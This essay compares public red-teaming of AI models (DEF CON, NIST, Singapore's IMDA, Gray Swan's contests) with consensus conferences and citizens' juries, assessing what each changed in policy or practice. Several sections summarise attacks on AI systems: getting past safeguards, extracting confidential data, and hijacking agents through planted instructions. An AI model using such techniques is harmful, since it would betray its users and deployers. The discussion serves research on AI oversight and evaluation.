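
The ARIA pilot gave NIST a new kind of test, but the *ARIA Pilot Evaluation Plan* (2024) had already listed better evaluation and measurement methods as an aim in May 2024, months before the public red-teaming began. The participants helped show that the method could work, so the pilot counts as a change in knowledge.

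The second exercise went less smoothly. Humane Intelligence invited the 30 highest scorers to a follow-up in October 2024 at CAMLIS, a conference on machine learning and information security in Arlington, Virginia. In *Red Teaming 2*, one of them, a humanities PhD, describes working with the others on four systems and talking to staff from NIST, the White House and companies including Microsoft and Meta. The participant remembers more than 500 people in the online round, somewhat more than the organisers counted.

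According to Kennedy and colleagues, the follow-up aimed to find weaknesses in products that four companies had volunteered and to see whether NIST's own list of generative AI risks was a useful guide for testers. The Decoder's *Political pressure reportedly kept a major AI vulnerability study under wraps*, which summarises a *Wired* investigation, reports that about 40 participants found 139 new ways around the systems' safeguards. They also reportedly found some of NIST's risk categories too vague to apply.

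That second finding could have led NIST to revise a government document, but the report never came out. A participant confirms this in *unofficial publication*, a post on a Williams College website, and notes that it was January 2025, when President Trump took office. The Decoder reports that people familiar with the matter told *Wired* that officials held the report back to avoid a clash with the incoming administration. NIST and the Commerce Department declined to comment. The change of president may not fully explain this, because a former NIST employee said that publishing such studies had been "very difficult" even under Biden.

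In July 2025 the Trump administration's AI action plan called for the same sort of testing. It also ordered the removal of terms such as "misinformation" and "climate change" from NIST's risk framework, a change unrelated to the red-teamers' findings.

Company representatives attended the exercise, so the developers may have fixed problems as a result. The only publicly visible effect was debate, and that was thanks to journalists. Kennedy and colleagues argue that red-teaming serves the public interest better when a public body is a partner, partly because this helps civil society keep its power to set the agenda. The CAMLIS exercise had a government partner, which they do not name, but the public still did not get to see the report.

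### Singapore

Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) is both a regulator and an agency for promoting the digital economy. In November and December 2024, it worked with Humane Intelligence on a red-teaming exercise to find out how language models handle Asian languages and cultures. At DEF CON that summer, the judges had struggled to grade examples in Japanese and Korean, so they ended up accepting only reports in English.

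IMDA's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge* (2025) describes two rounds of testing. In the first, 54 experts in fields such as linguistics and sociology came to Singapore from nine countries. In the second, 308 people from seven countries took part online. The participants tested Anthropic's Claude, Meta's Llama, Cohere's Aya and SEA-LION, a Southeast Asian model built in Singapore. Annotators accepted 1,335 examples of biased answers from the first round and 1,887 from the second.

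Before testing began, the experts helped decide what to test for. In online workshops, they listed the three kinds of bias that mattered most in each country. The Indian group added caste, and the South Korean group added physical appearance. At DEF CON in 2023, by contrast, the categories came from a White House document. Singapore's experts had control closer to that of a lay panel at a consensus conference, although partner institutes had picked them for their expertise.

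About 69% of the successful attempts in the first round were in regional languages and 31% in English. IMDA takes this as a sign that safeguards work less well outside English, but adds that the testers' language skills partly explain the gap. It treats all its findings as indicative because testers used different prompts on different models and annotators disagreed about what counted as harmful bias.

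The *Global Index on Responsible AI* (2026) lists the exercise as a "bright spot" and repeats the finding that safeguards were weaker in regional languages, but omits IMDA's caveat about the testers. IMDA reported that India's national AI programme was looking into a similar exercise covering more of the country's languages.

The exercise counts as having changed a document or test because participants helped write a new list of biases and IMDA published its testing method for others to copy. IMDA said it would build benchmarks from the data. It gave developers non-binding advice, such as to tell users which languages a model handles badly, but the report contains no replies from the four developers.

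IMDA's *Challenge Report* (2026) describes a second challenge, held in January 2026, as an invitation-only event for more than 80 experts from 14 countries, with observers from an Association of Southeast Asian Nations working group on AI governance. This time the testers tried to extract confidential data from seven simulated applications, first in English and then in a regional language. The applications did worse in the regional languages than in English in three of the four categories of attack, in one case by only a percentage point, and better in the fourth.

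IMDA's partners had built the applications for the challenge, so there was no product in use to repair. The report lists fixes that developers "may wish to consider". A regulator has now gathered evidence from outsiders twice, roughly as the weaker claim for public red-teaming describes, and has so far responded with guidance.

### Gray Swan's contests

Gray Swan, an AI security company in Pittsburgh, directly turns what participants find into tests. Since September 2024 it has run contests on its Arena website, where anyone can compete for prize money by getting AI models to break their rules. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025), a paper on one of the early contests, explains that the company continuously adds entries to open benchmarks and public leaderboards. Later models may then be tested against attacks that volunteers invented.

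Several of the contests have tested AI agents, which carry out tasks such as handling email or writing code. An outsider can sometimes hijack an agent by planting instructions in material it reads. In late 2025 Gray Swan held a contest to test how well agents resist this, with funding from the UK's AI Security Institute and several AI companies. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which is part of NIST, helped analyse the results.

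CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* reports that more than 400 people made over 250,000 attack attempts on 13 models. Every model failed at least once, but some failed far more often than others, and more capable models were not always more secure.

The organisers hid the models' names so that participants would not favour or avoid particular companies. The resulting paper, *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026), identifies the developers, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, xAI and DeepSeek. CAISI suggests that such comparisons can help customers judge the risks of models they might adopt. If customers use them that way, companies have a commercial reason to improve, which the unlabelled results from DEF CON could not give them.

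CAISI, a government body, is to receive the contest data, including the participants' attack strategies, and plans to use it to improve its own security tests. The developer Reflection AI used the Arena to test its new model, according to its *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). By then Gray Swan had repeated the contest several times, most recently in August 2026. Public red-teaming has therefore changed how at least one developer tests a model, though the developer still decides how many failures are too many.

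The contests may also have changed products. Gray Swan's chief executive, Matt Fredrikson, told Fortune that in the first contest, in 2024, skilled participants could usually get past the safeguards of even the best-protected models within about a day. *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest* (Kahn, 2026) reports that companies have since made their models much more robust. Companies presumably pay for contests because they learn from them, but they also test their models themselves and hire specialists, and nobody has worked out how much of the improvement came from public entries.

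Gray Swan relaunched the Arena on October 20, 2026, with a three-week contest and $300,000 in prizes from Anthropic, Meta, Google DeepMind and Reflection AI. The best performer on the original site was a Melbourne lawyer who was good at tricking chatbots. Attacking an agent takes more technical skill than tricking a chatbot, and Fredrikson said that fewer people are now both able and willing to do it. The Arena's online community still has about 15,000 members, though Fredrikson thinks it would be shrinking if the company had not worked to keep people interested. The new site offers lessons and easier challenges for beginners. Even so, fewer members of the public may be able to take part as the contests focus more on the risks that worry developers most.

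### Release decisions

No organiser, government, developer, journalist or participant has reported that a company delayed, restricted or withdrew a model because of what the public found at these events, or that the law changed as a result. The most anyone has reported is a change to a document or test.

| Event | Participants | Who received the results | Highest documented influence |
|---|---|---|---|
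| DEF CON 2023 | 2,244 | The companies; the public, without vendor names | Knowledge or debate |
| DEF CON 2024 | 495 | The vendor panel and the public | Changed document |
| NIST ARIA pilot, 2024 | 457 enrolled | NIST; the public, in a 2025 report | Knowledge or debate |
| CAMLIS follow-up, 2024 | About 30 to 40 | The organisers and their government partner; the public, through the press | Knowledge or debate |
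| Singapore, 2024 | 362 | IMDA and the public | Changed document or test |
| Singapore, 2026 | Over 80 | IMDA and the public | Knowledge or debate |
| Gray Swan, late 2025 | Over 400 | Sponsors, the US and UK institutes, and the public | Changed test |

A red-teaming event might have led a company to change its plans without telling anyone. That would do little for legitimacy, because a company that doesn't disclose its reasons fails Lazar's publicity requirement.

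Timing probably explains much of the gap. Participants mostly test finished models, often after the developer has decided to release them. The developer could still restrict or withdraw a model afterwards, but none of these accounts describes a developer that promised beforehand to do so if volunteers found a serious enough problem.

Public contests also give testers less access to models than private testing can. Fredrikson told Kahn that every model on the public Arena has its safeguards in place. Gray Swan runs separate private arenas for AI companies, where vetted testers who have signed non-disclosure agreements sometimes work on models without safeguards, and it helps companies test models before release. Its testers are more likely to affect a release decision through this private work than through the public contests, but the public can't see what they find.

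Governments' own specialists also work in private. CyberScoop reported that OpenAI worked with the UK's AI Security Institute between May and August 2025 to test and improve the safeguards of GPT-5 and ChatGPT Agent against biological misuse. The company gave the institute unreleased versions of its safeguards, models with no guardrails, and internal guidance on its safety work. OpenAI dropped GPT-6.1 Astra in 2026 because of its internal tests.

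## What consensus conferences have changed

Consensus conferences have a longer record than public red-teaming events. Denmark held more than 20 between 1987 and 2011, according to Participedia, an online catalogue of participation exercises. *Between Consensus and Citizens* (Marris and Joly, 1999) reports at least 19 more in other countries by the end of 1999. Observers credit the lay panels with measures that the Danish parliament passed after several of the conferences, but it is harder to show that parliament would have acted differently without the panels.

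### How the Danish Board of Technology changed the format

The original medical conferences grew out of a controversy over breast cancer screening, according to *Evaluating the Impact of the First U.S. Citizens' Panel* (Guston, 1998). A panel of doctors can estimate how many tumours a screening programme would find, but it has no special standing on whether anyone should breed genetically modified animals.

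The Danish Board of Technology turned to lay panels for advice on that broader kind of question. Hendriks (2005), in *Lay Citizen Deliberations*, writes that the Board wanted to show policymakers the social context of new technologies and to stimulate an informed public debate.

The Board began in 1986 as a temporary body and became an independent public institution under a 1995 law. Supporting parliament was one of its main tasks from the start, according to the *Comparative Table of Parliamentary TA Institutions* from EPTA, the European network of bodies that assess technology for parliaments.

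This link gave the Board a reason to hold conferences when MPs could use them. The encyclopedia entry *Consensus Conferences* explains that the Board convened a panel several months before parliament had to deal with an issue. The Board could also ask a panel about a real choice, such as whether Denmark should allow gene therapy at all, which was one of the questions at the September 1995 conference recorded in its *Consensus Conference on Gene Therapy*.

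MPs were also under some pressure to answer the panels. Goodin and Dryzek (2006) write in *Deliberative Impacts* that Danes expected parliament and the parties to respond explicitly to a panel's recommendations, although no law required it. This expectation was weaker than a duty, because nobody had promised a response in advance. Still, an MP who ignored a panel risked having to explain why, especially since the Board then organised local debates on the same subject.

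### The 1987 conference on gene technology

Danes were already arguing about gene technology when the Board convened its first lay panel. In the mid-1980s NOAH, the Danish affiliate of Friends of the Earth, published booklets calling for a law on the release of genetically modified organisms (GMOs) into the environment. Levidow (2007), in *Contesting Lay/Expert Boundaries*, writes that a "green" majority in parliament passed such a law in 1986. It prohibited releases unless enough was known about their ecological effects. The Scientist's *Danes Ban Genetic Release* reported at the time that the environment minister could still approve releases "in special cases".

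Toft (1996), in *Denmark*, calls the law a virtual ban but says it could not create public trust by itself. Parliament therefore paid for a public information campaign from 1987 to 1990. Some of the money went to trade unions and to NOAH, which organised ten public conferences on subjects from animal welfare to biological warfare.

The Board timed its own conference, "Gene Technology in Industry and Agriculture", to coincide with parliament's debate in 1987. The lay panel's report covered ethics as well as risk. The technology was still young enough for the advice to matter; Marris and Joly point out that farmers did not grow genetically modified (GM) crops on a large scale until 1996.

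Parliament then voted to exclude animals from the national research programme on gene technology for 1987 to 1990. Levidow describes this as accepting one of the panel's key recommendations. The programme would not fund research on genetically modified animals, but the vote did not ban that research.

Levidow thinks the conference eventually had a deeper effect through the wider public debate. Over the next three years the Board and the Danish Adult Education Association supported more than 500 local meetings on biotechnology. Parliament's environment committee questioned regulators closely about GM crops, often using questions from campaigners. Danish officials in turn urged the European Union to consider how the crops would affect herbicide use and farming. By then so many people were involved that nobody could isolate the lay panel's contribution.

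### Did the panel cause the vote?

There are good reasons to suspect a coincidence. A year earlier, parliament had almost banned the release of GMOs, and MPs who supported that law might have refused to fund work on GM animals whatever a lay panel said. The panel had also lived through the same public argument as the MPs, so both may have been responding to the same mood. Goodin and Dryzek accept that nobody can prove a Danish conference was the decisive influence, and that sceptics might think the policy would have been the same without it.

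However, the vote matched a specific recommendation, and the 1986 law had not already settled the matter. That law addressed the risk of organisms escaping into the environment, which is not an obvious reason to withhold money from animal research in a closed laboratory. An ethical objection to altering animals would be. Both the panel and campaigners had discussed ethics, so this evidence is suggestive at best.

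The case that the panel influenced the research programme would be strong if a draft from before the conference included animals and MPs cited the panel when they took animals out. Neither Levidow nor Goodin and Dryzek mention such a draft.

Joss (1998) took another approach in *Danish consensus conferences as a model of participatory technology assessment*, surveying Danish MPs by post and interviewing some in depth. According to Guston, the survey covered whether conference reports had led to laws or guidelines, and whether MPs had found them useful in party discussions and parliamentary debates. Asking MPs reveals more about their reasons than comparing dates can, but they may remember a lay panel as more important than it was, because listening to citizens reflects well on them.

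Joss concluded that participation helps elected institutions assess technology but does not replace their own assessment. The 1987 case fits that conclusion, because the panel probably gave a sympathetic parliament a specific proposal and a public reason to adopt it. The panel probably changed a rule, which is the highest level on the scale used for red-teaming events, though nobody has shown that the vote would have gone the other way without the panel.

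### Food irradiation, genetic testing and a company's plans

In 1989 the Board held conferences on food irradiation, which uses radiation to preserve food, and on mapping the human genome. Goodin and Dryzek quote an account that credits the conferences of the late 1980s with two more changes to Danish policy. Parliament banned irradiating any food except dry spices, and it limited the use of genetic screening in decisions about jobs and insurance.

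The irradiation rule's exception for dry spices is unusual and could help to establish where the rule came from. If the lay panel was the first to suggest the exception, the match is unlikely to be a coincidence. If officials were already planning it, the panel may simply have agreed with them. Goodin and Dryzek don't say who thought of it.

The evidence on genetic screening is a little stronger, because Guston cites Joss's study of MPs to support the claim that the genome conference led to legislation. In both cases, the conference probably changed the rules.

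Three such decisions in a few years are more persuasive than one. But Goodin and Dryzek chose their examples to show how lay panels can succeed, and they leave others to explain why only some panels have an impact. The Board held more than 20 conferences, and three successes from its first few years are weak evidence of how often the rest made a difference.

A Danish panel may also have changed a company's plans. In 1992 it criticised designing animals to withstand the harsh conditions of existing farms, but supported genetic engineering to help treat incurable diseases. According to an account that Goodin and Dryzek quote, the biotechnology company Novo Nordisk then re-evaluated its research strategy to concentrate on work the public was more likely to approve of, such as using animals to produce drugs for severe illnesses.

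No law required Novo Nordisk to do this. Representatives of Danish industry said that public assessment helped companies predict objections and improve products early. The account describes a change in what the company intended to develop, but does not cover what it went on to make. Even so, the panel had told the company which uses of a technology people found acceptable, information that a list of faults in a finished product would not have provided.

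### Britain, 1994: no decision to influence

The British conference on plant biotechnology followed the Danish procedure closely. Times Higher Education reported that the 16 lay people came from all over the country and put seven key questions to the experts. The Science Museum in London organised the conference, and the Biotechnology and Biological Sciences Research Council, a public research funder, paid for it.

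The research council had been reluctant, and Levidow writes that it agreed partly because GM crops seemed the least contentious area of biotechnology. Civil servants objected that the subject was not under policy debate, and parliament had no relevant decision to make. The director of parliament's science office sat on the steering committee, but the office had no official part in the conference.

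The panel still disagreed with the government. It opposed any extension of patent rights and asked for compulsory labelling of GM food. It also described British regulation as among the strictest, with room for improvement. The organisers had told panel members to write a single report with no minority views. The members had worried in private about who controlled the technology, but most of that concern appeared in the report only as points about safety and patents.

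Different groups could use the panel's report for different purposes. The organisers announced that the panel had given plant biotechnology its "qualified support". A campaign group, the Genetics Forum, published extracts under the title "Whose consensus?" to emphasise where the panel and the government disagreed. Environment ministry officials thought the report would help them defend existing rules against pressure from industry and other ministries.

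The conference's documented influence was on knowledge and debate. According to Guston, it drew 128 press reports and 25 radio broadcasts, after 18 months of organisation and with a full-time member of staff for the media. Saving a rule that ministers were about to scrap would count as a high level of influence, but Levidow doesn't claim that the report did so.

### France, 1998: a parliamentary link that the government kept at a distance

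The French conference was connected to parliament and dealt with a subject on which the government had urgent decisions to make. In November 1997 a new left-green government announced that farmers could grow one variety of GM maize. In the same press release it promised a public debate on GMOs, using the Danish model. Campaigners complained that the government was consulting people about a decision it had already made.

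Marris and Joly explain that the debate was useful to ministers because it gave them a legitimate reason to wait before approving more GM plants. The European Commission and the United States were pressing France to let in more GM products, while many French voters and the Green party opposed them. The government said it would approve no GM plants other than maize until the debate was over and studies had shown that the plants posed no environmental risk. It did not say what it would do with the panel's advice.

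The government handed the conference to OPECST, a parliamentary office that assesses science and technology. The office organised it in six months, about half the time the Danes consider necessary. It kept campaigners and industry off the steering committee and hired a marketing agency to recruit the panel, because organisers feared that interest groups would plant volunteers. OPECST repeatedly stressed that 15 citizens could not represent France or replace elected politicians. The conference took place in June 1998, while France was hosting the football World Cup.

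The panel members surprised observers by interrupting the experts and pressing them on points they had avoided. According to Levidow, the panel asked for clear labelling, a way to trace GM ingredients, public research into ecological risks and a bigger role for society in scientific advice. Some members wanted a moratorium until these conditions were met, but the panel did not vote for or against GM crops.

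The government never responded explicitly. The president of OPECST, the MP Jean-Yves Le Déaut, drew on the hearings to make his own recommendations. The panel had proposed putting a citizens' commission inside the government's scientific advisory committee, but OPECST recommended keeping the two separate.

Soon afterwards the government announced stricter regulation, broader scientific advice and more independent research on risk. Levidow believes that the panel strengthened the case for these measures, which not everyone in government had supported. But the government had promised better labelling and a more open expert committee in November 1997, before the panel existed. There is therefore evidence that the panel influenced debate, and perhaps that it helped ministers who already wanted reform.

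### The United States, 1997: Guston's evaluation

The American conference on telecommunications and democracy had even less connection to government, but researchers examined its effects more thoroughly than those of the other conferences. Guston and nine graduate students interviewed 37 people seven to nine months afterwards, including 14 of the 15 panel members and 14 of the 16 experts.

In April 1997, a group of universities, foundations and non-profits held the conference at Tufts University, near Boston, for about $64,000. The group included the Loka Institute, which promotes public participation in science. Organisers found nine panel members by telephoning random numbers, and six more through posters and community groups to make the panel more diverse.

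The panel presented a four-page statement on the third day. Many experts could not stay for the whole event, so the panel never cross-examined them together. Sclove, the director of Loka, regretted this in *Telecommunications and the future of democracy*, because cross-examination lets lay people play experts off against one another.

Guston examined whether the panel had affected public decisions or how policymakers think, and what the experts, organisers and lay people had learned. None of the interviewees could name a law, regulation or budget that had changed because of the panel, and they agreed on this more than on any other point.

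They suggested several reasons. The organisers mainly wanted to find out whether the format would work in the United States. Congress had overhauled telecommunications law in 1996, and the remaining regulatory decisions were much more detailed than the panel's broad statement. The only federal participants were a congressman's aide and an official who handled relations with Congress for a Commerce Department agency. A severe snowstorm kept a *New York Times* reporter away.

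The panel members also reduced their influence by choosing to discuss things other than the upcoming legislation the organisers had briefed them on. Guston points out that control over the agenda can marginalise a panel as well as empower it. The Danish Board reduced this danger by choosing a topic that parliament was about to consider.

Of the 14 panel members the students interviewed, nine said they had learned some or a lot about telecommunications, two had enrolled in computer classes, and all said they would be very likely to take part again. Only four felt more able to influence public policy. A member of the steering committee briefed three federal agencies about the panel, and students at McMaster University in Canada copied the format to debate compulsory laptops.

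The telecommunications panel changed what policymakers knew, though they learned more about lay panels than about telecommunications. Guston considered it a successful demonstration of the concept, but argued that holding further panels without trying to influence policy would be "a cruel hoax on the participants".

### Why the same procedure had different effects

These conferences all used roughly the same procedure, so the procedure alone can't explain why their results differed. The organisers had very different relationships with decision-makers.

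| Conference | Who ran it | What decision-makers were considering | Highest influence the evidence supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Denmark, gene technology, 1987 | A body that parliament had set up | Parliament was debating gene technology | Probable changed rule |
| Denmark, food irradiation, 1989 | The same body | Whether to permit irradiated food | Probable changed rule |
| Denmark, human genome, 1989 | The same body | Limits on genetic screening | Probable changed rule |
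| Britain, plant biotechnology, 1994 | A museum, with a research funder | No relevant decision in parliament | Knowledge or debate |
| United States, telecommunications, 1997 | Universities and non-profits | Detailed regulations that the panel did not address | Knowledge or debate |
| France, GM food, 1998 | A parliamentary office, at the government's request | Approval of further GM crops | Knowledge or debate |

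In *Deliberative innovation to different effect*, Dryzek and Tucker (2008) offer an explanation based on a comparison of Denmark, France and the United States. They looked only at conferences on GM food, and so not at the American telecommunications panel, which means the topic can't be the cause of the differences.

Dryzek and Tucker call Denmark "actively inclusive", meaning that the state seeks out different groups and brings them into policymaking. The funding for NOAH is an example. In such a system, a lay panel becomes another regular source of advice, a use they call "integrative". France is "exclusive", because the state gives outside groups little access. Its government used the conference in a "managerial" way, to handle a controversy. The United States is "passively inclusive", since anyone may lobby but the state does little to bring people in. Supporters of a panel then have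 to promote its conclusions like any other pressure group, which Dryzek and Tucker call "advocacy".

The telecommunications panel fits this description, although it was not part of their study. Private groups organised it, then tried to interest politicians in the results. One organiser arranged for a former student to hand-deliver the statement to Vice President Al Gore's office.

A comparison of three countries can't separate the effect of the political system from the effects of their other differences. Timing is an obvious rival explanation. Denmark held its first conference while the technology was new, but most other countries waited until GM food was on sale and people were protesting. Marris and Joly suspect that these governments wanted a way out of a conflict more than advice about the future. The strength of campaign groups also matters. Joss found that participation is more likely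 to be effective when connected to a strong and articulate civil society, and Denmark had campaigners and unions that kept the subject in public debate between conferences.

A conference can affect a debate even without a state like Denmark's behind it. Goodin and Dryzek describe one on GM food in Australia in 1999, when the subject had received little public discussion. The biotechnology company Monsanto sent a representative who treated the lay panel as people in need of reassurance, and the panel reacted with hostility. The company changed its communications strategy, and politicians cited the conference in later debates. The change was in how Monsanto talked about its products, so it too belongs under knowledge and debate.

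These cases suggest that better recruitment or a longer programme would not be enough to give public red-teaming events influence over release decisions. The Americans at Tufts recruited more carefully than the Danes, who relied on people answering advertisements, but the Danes had an audience that was about to make a decision and expected to hear from them.

### The end of the Danish Board's public funding

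That audience did not last. In November 2011 news spread that Denmark might close the Board in its 2012 national budget. EPTA (2011) sent the president of the Danish parliament an open letter praising the Board's leading role in assessing technology and involving the public.

Denmark's parliament closed the Danish Board of Technology through *Lov om ophævelse af lov om Teknologirådet* (Folketinget, 2012), which repealed the Board's founding law and took effect on June 20, 2012. The research ministry took over the Board's assets and debts, dismissed its governing board and wound up its activities.

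A non-profit foundation with almost the same name carried on the work, including consensus conferences. According to EPTA, the foundation supports itself through commercial activities and uses the revenue for the common good. The parliamentary committee that examined the repeal welcomed future cooperation, but without committing Folketinget, the Danish parliament, to any specific use of its resources. The foundation had to develop closer relations with individual committees, and EPTA expected it to pay more attention to decision-makers other than parliament.

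The closure shows how little protected the arrangement. Parliament had created the Board, decided how seriously to take its lay panels, and could abolish it by an ordinary vote. The custom of responding to panels gave citizens no right to be heard. The closure doesn't prove that MPs disliked what the panels told them, since governments cut budgets for many reasons. An AI company that pays for its own public red-teaming can stop even more easily than Parliament could, because it doesn't need to hold a vote or repeal a law.

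## What citizens' juries and assemblies have changed

A citizens' jury begins with a sponsor that wants a question answered, so in principle it has the attentive audience that consensus conferences outside Denmark mostly lacked. But the sponsor also chooses the question and, unless someone else makes the decision, how much of the jury's answer to use.

The method's two inventors, Ned Crosby and Peter Dienel, ran it differently. Crosby's organisation, the Jefferson Center in Minnesota, put a small group through something like a trial. Dienel had several groups of about 25 people work through the same programme in parallel, then combined their conclusions in a "citizens' report" for the public authority that commissioned it. When separate groups hear the same evidence and agree, their answer is less likely to be due to one persuasive member.

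### NanoJury UK, 2005

In 2005 Greenpeace UK and Mark Welland, a materials scientist at Cambridge University, proposed a jury on nanotechnology, the engineering of materials at the scale of molecules. Britain had recently had a bitter argument over GM crops, in which critics accused the government of asking for people's views too late. NanoJury UK was meant to move the discussion "upstream", while the technology could still change.

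Jasber Singh, in *The UK Nanojury as 'upstream' public engagement*, describes a 12-week process in West Yorkshire. For the first six weeks the jurors discussed the exclusion of young people, a subject they had chosen, and helped find the witnesses. For the last six they discussed nanotechnology, and the organisers chose the witnesses, which Singh thinks gave the jurors little more than a passive role. The organisers recruited 25 people, some at random from the electoral roll and others through community groups. *Democratic Technologies*, a 2007 report by the Nanotechnology Engagement Group, lists only 16 jurors.

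The jury made 20 recommendations, six of them unanimous. It wanted more openness about public spending on nanotechnology, and a role for public juries at the start of privately funded research. It also wanted manufacturers to label nanoparticles in plain English and test them for safety as if they were new substances.

Adrian Butt, who chaired the group that coordinated nanotechnology policy across government, received the verdict at a launch event in London. *Nanojury UK*, a post on the blog Soft Machines by Richard Jones, a physicist involved in the project, reports that Butt promised to put the recommendations to the group and report back. Butt also warned that such exercises "will not by themselves directly determine policy" but would provide "social intelligence". The Department of Trade and Industry promised a response "in the short term", but when Singh wrote his account, it had neither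 responded nor explained why.

Butt seemed pleased with the verdict, which he saw as nearly endorsing what the government was already doing. A nanotechnology company was comfortable with it too. Greenpeace's Doug Parr was a little disappointed, and noted that the recommendations did not mention a moratorium, although one witness had argued for one. Jones suspected that newspapers would have paid more attention to a hostile verdict.

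The demand for labels and safety tests had a better chance of affecting policy than the jury's other demands. But the Royal Society and the Royal Academy of Engineering had recommended much the same in 2004, so the jury could hardly have taken the credit if the government had adopted it. On the scale used for red-teaming events, NanoJury UK reached the level of knowledge or debate. Its clearest effect was on broadcasting. BBC Radio 4's *Today* programme liked the format enough to commission its own jury, on youth crime.

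### Accuracy or explanation: the British juries of 2019

In April 2018 the British government told the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which enforces data protection law, to produce guidance on explaining decisions made with AI. The ICO worked with the Alan Turing Institute, the national institute for AI, and commissioned two citizens' juries to help with the guidance. According to the ICO's *Project explAIn Interim report* (2019), the two bodies thought surveys and focus groups would not explore such a complicated subject in enough depth. The ICO shared the juries with a health research centre in Manchester that was studying public attitudes to AI in medicine.

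The jurors had to decide whether an AI system should be explainable even if this made it less accurate. The systems that are best at finding complicated patterns may also be the hardest to explain, so a patient might have to choose between a more accurate diagnosis and one that a doctor can explain.

*Trading off accuracy and explainability in AI decision-making* (van der Veer, Riste and colleagues, 2021) reports that the organisers of two citizens' juries advertised for jurors, mainly on a job website. They received 451 applications and chose 18 people each for juries in Manchester and Coventry. The jurors roughly matched the population of England on age, gender, ethnicity and education, and matched a national survey on how comfortable people felt about automated decisions. Everyone in the pool had answered an advertisement, so the selection was less strict than inviting people at random.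 Each juror was paid £500 for five days' work, plus £25 for expenses.

Both juries followed the same programme in February 2019. On the first two days, one expert explained the trade-off, another explained the law, and two more argued for accuracy and for explanation respectively. An oversight panel of three people had checked the materials for bias. The jurors then spent two days on four imaginary cases:

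- the National Health Service (NHS) uses AI to diagnose strokes;
- a company uses it to shortlist job applicants;
- the NHS uses it to match donated kidneys with patients;
- a police force uses it to choose offenders for a rehabilitation programme instead of prosecution.

In each case they had to choose between three systems. The least accurate one could always show its reasoning from start to finish. The middle one, about as accurate as a human expert, could show which factors mattered but not how. The most accurate one could explain almost nothing. The 36 jurors voted as follows:

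| Case | 75% accurate, full explanation | 85% accurate, partial explanation | 95% accurate, no explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stroke diagnosis | 0 | 5 | 31 |
| Kidney matching | 1 | 2 | 33 |
| Job shortlisting | 7 | 20 | 9 |
| Rehabilitation of offenders | 15 | 13 | 8 |

Jurors wanted accuracy in medicine because mistakes could kill patients or waste kidneys, and because a doctor could explain more later. One compared a patient who gets a kidney to a lottery winner, who doesn't need to know the order in which the balls came out. Jurors saw less need for accuracy in recruitment, since there might not be one best person for a job, and thought rejected applicants could use an explanation to improve. They argued most passionately about offenders. Many thought offenders and victims should be able to follow the reasoning, and some doubted that a computer could judge anyone's potential to reoffend.

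The two juries voted similarly except on recruitment. In Coventry, 14 of the 18 jurors chose the middle of the three systems, while the Manchester jurors split equally among them. If the ICO had run only the Coventry jury, it might have concluded that informed citizens had a clear preference about recruitment. Running parallel groups, as Dienel did, guards against this mistake.

#### From the votes to the guidance

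In March 2019 the ICO and the Turing Institute showed the results to data scientists, executives, lawyers and others who work with AI. These practitioners generally considered the jurors' requirements modest and achievable. The interim report, published that June, included an outline of the guidance that the two bodies had refined in light of the research. The outline made context a guiding principle and proposed a list of explanation types from which an organisation could choose one to suit the situation.

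The ICO's draft guidance, *Explaining decisions made with AI* (2019), also took a similar view to the jurors on when an AI decision should be explained. Only one juror had thought that organisations should explain an AI decision where a person would not normally explain theirs. Under the draft guidance, anyone who would expect an explanation from a human should expect one from the people accountable for an AI system.

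The final version, from May 2020, lists five factors that affect what kind of explanation people want: the setting, the impact of the decision, the data, the urgency and the audience. It attributes them to the project's own research, "particularly with members of the public". The ICO also consulted organisations on the draft, and ICO (2020) reports that 24 of 31 respondents thought the five factors reflected their experience.

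The final guidance is especially close to the jurors' reasoning on when explanations are useful. The jurors had said that an explanation was of limited use in the medical cases because patients could not change the facts behind the decision, whereas a job applicant could learn from feedback. The guidance similarly distinguishes between biological data and data about behaviour. It suggests that patients may mainly want to know what a diagnosis means for them and whether the system is safe, while someone refused a loan may want the reasons so that they can change their spending.

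The regulator published its plan, its draft and its final text, and said that the public research had shaped them. The Danish votes of the 1980s have no comparable record. But the practitioners had also insisted that context was important, and data protection law already required "meaningful" information, which depends on who receives it. Two of van der Veer's co-authors worked for the ICO and others had run the juries, so they had an interest in finding that the juries had some influence. The guidance would probably have mentioned context anyway, but the jurors seem to have changed what it said about context.

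The most striking result was that large majorities of jurors accepted medical AI that explained almost nothing. Van der Veer and colleagues conclude that a universal right to an explanation may not serve citizens' interests. The ICO did not go as far as the jurors. Its draft told organisations that they were legally expected to explain any AI-assisted decision involving personal data to the people affected. A regulator can't waive a legal requirement, even if 36 jurors would accept less, so the jurors influenced only the type of explanation people should get.

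When the jurors ranked ways to build confidence in AI decisions, six of their top ten concerned education or public awareness. The practitioners disagreed about whether government, trade bodies or the companies using AI should be responsible for this. The ICO promised only to consider how the guidance and its other work could help.

The ICO's guidance, *Explaining decisions made with AI*, also has limited force. It is not a statutory code, and its web version is marked as under review because of a data law passed in June 2025.

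#### How the question shaped the verdict

The organisers made up the accuracy figures to give jurors a clear choice between accuracy and explanation. Some experts, including some at the ICO's own meetings, object that the choice is false because highly accurate systems can often be explained. The ICO admitted that its design may have led jurors to put too much weight on accuracy. The questions encouraged them to think about the majority who would get a correct decision, and some practitioners doubted that the jurors would have given up explanations so readily if they had imagined being misdiagnosed.

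The witnesses differed between the cases too. In the medical cases, jurors heard from a kidney patient waiting for a donor and a support worker from a stroke charity. In the other cases, they heard from recruitment staff and criminal justice experts, who would use the systems, but not from applicants or offenders. Van der Veer and colleagues accept that this may have affected the comparison.

The votes still have some value, because the same invented figures applied to all four cases and so can't explain why jurors treated kidneys and job applications so differently. But the figures make it risky to conclude that the public would accept unexplained medical AI in general. A Danish lay panel, which wrote its own questions, could have asked why nobody was offering a system that was both accurate and explainable. The British jurors could raise that in discussion, but they had to vote for one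 of the three systems.

### "Without filter": the French climate convention

The ICO never promised to adopt what its jurors said. President Emmanuel Macron came much closer when he set up France's Citizens' Convention on Climate, after protests that began over a fuel tax. The convention's 150 members, chosen by lot, had to work out how France could cut its greenhouse gas emissions by at least 40% from 1990 levels by 2030, in a spirit of social justice. In April 2019 Macron pledged to submit their proposals "without filter" to a referendum, to a vote in parliament or directly to the officials who write regulations.

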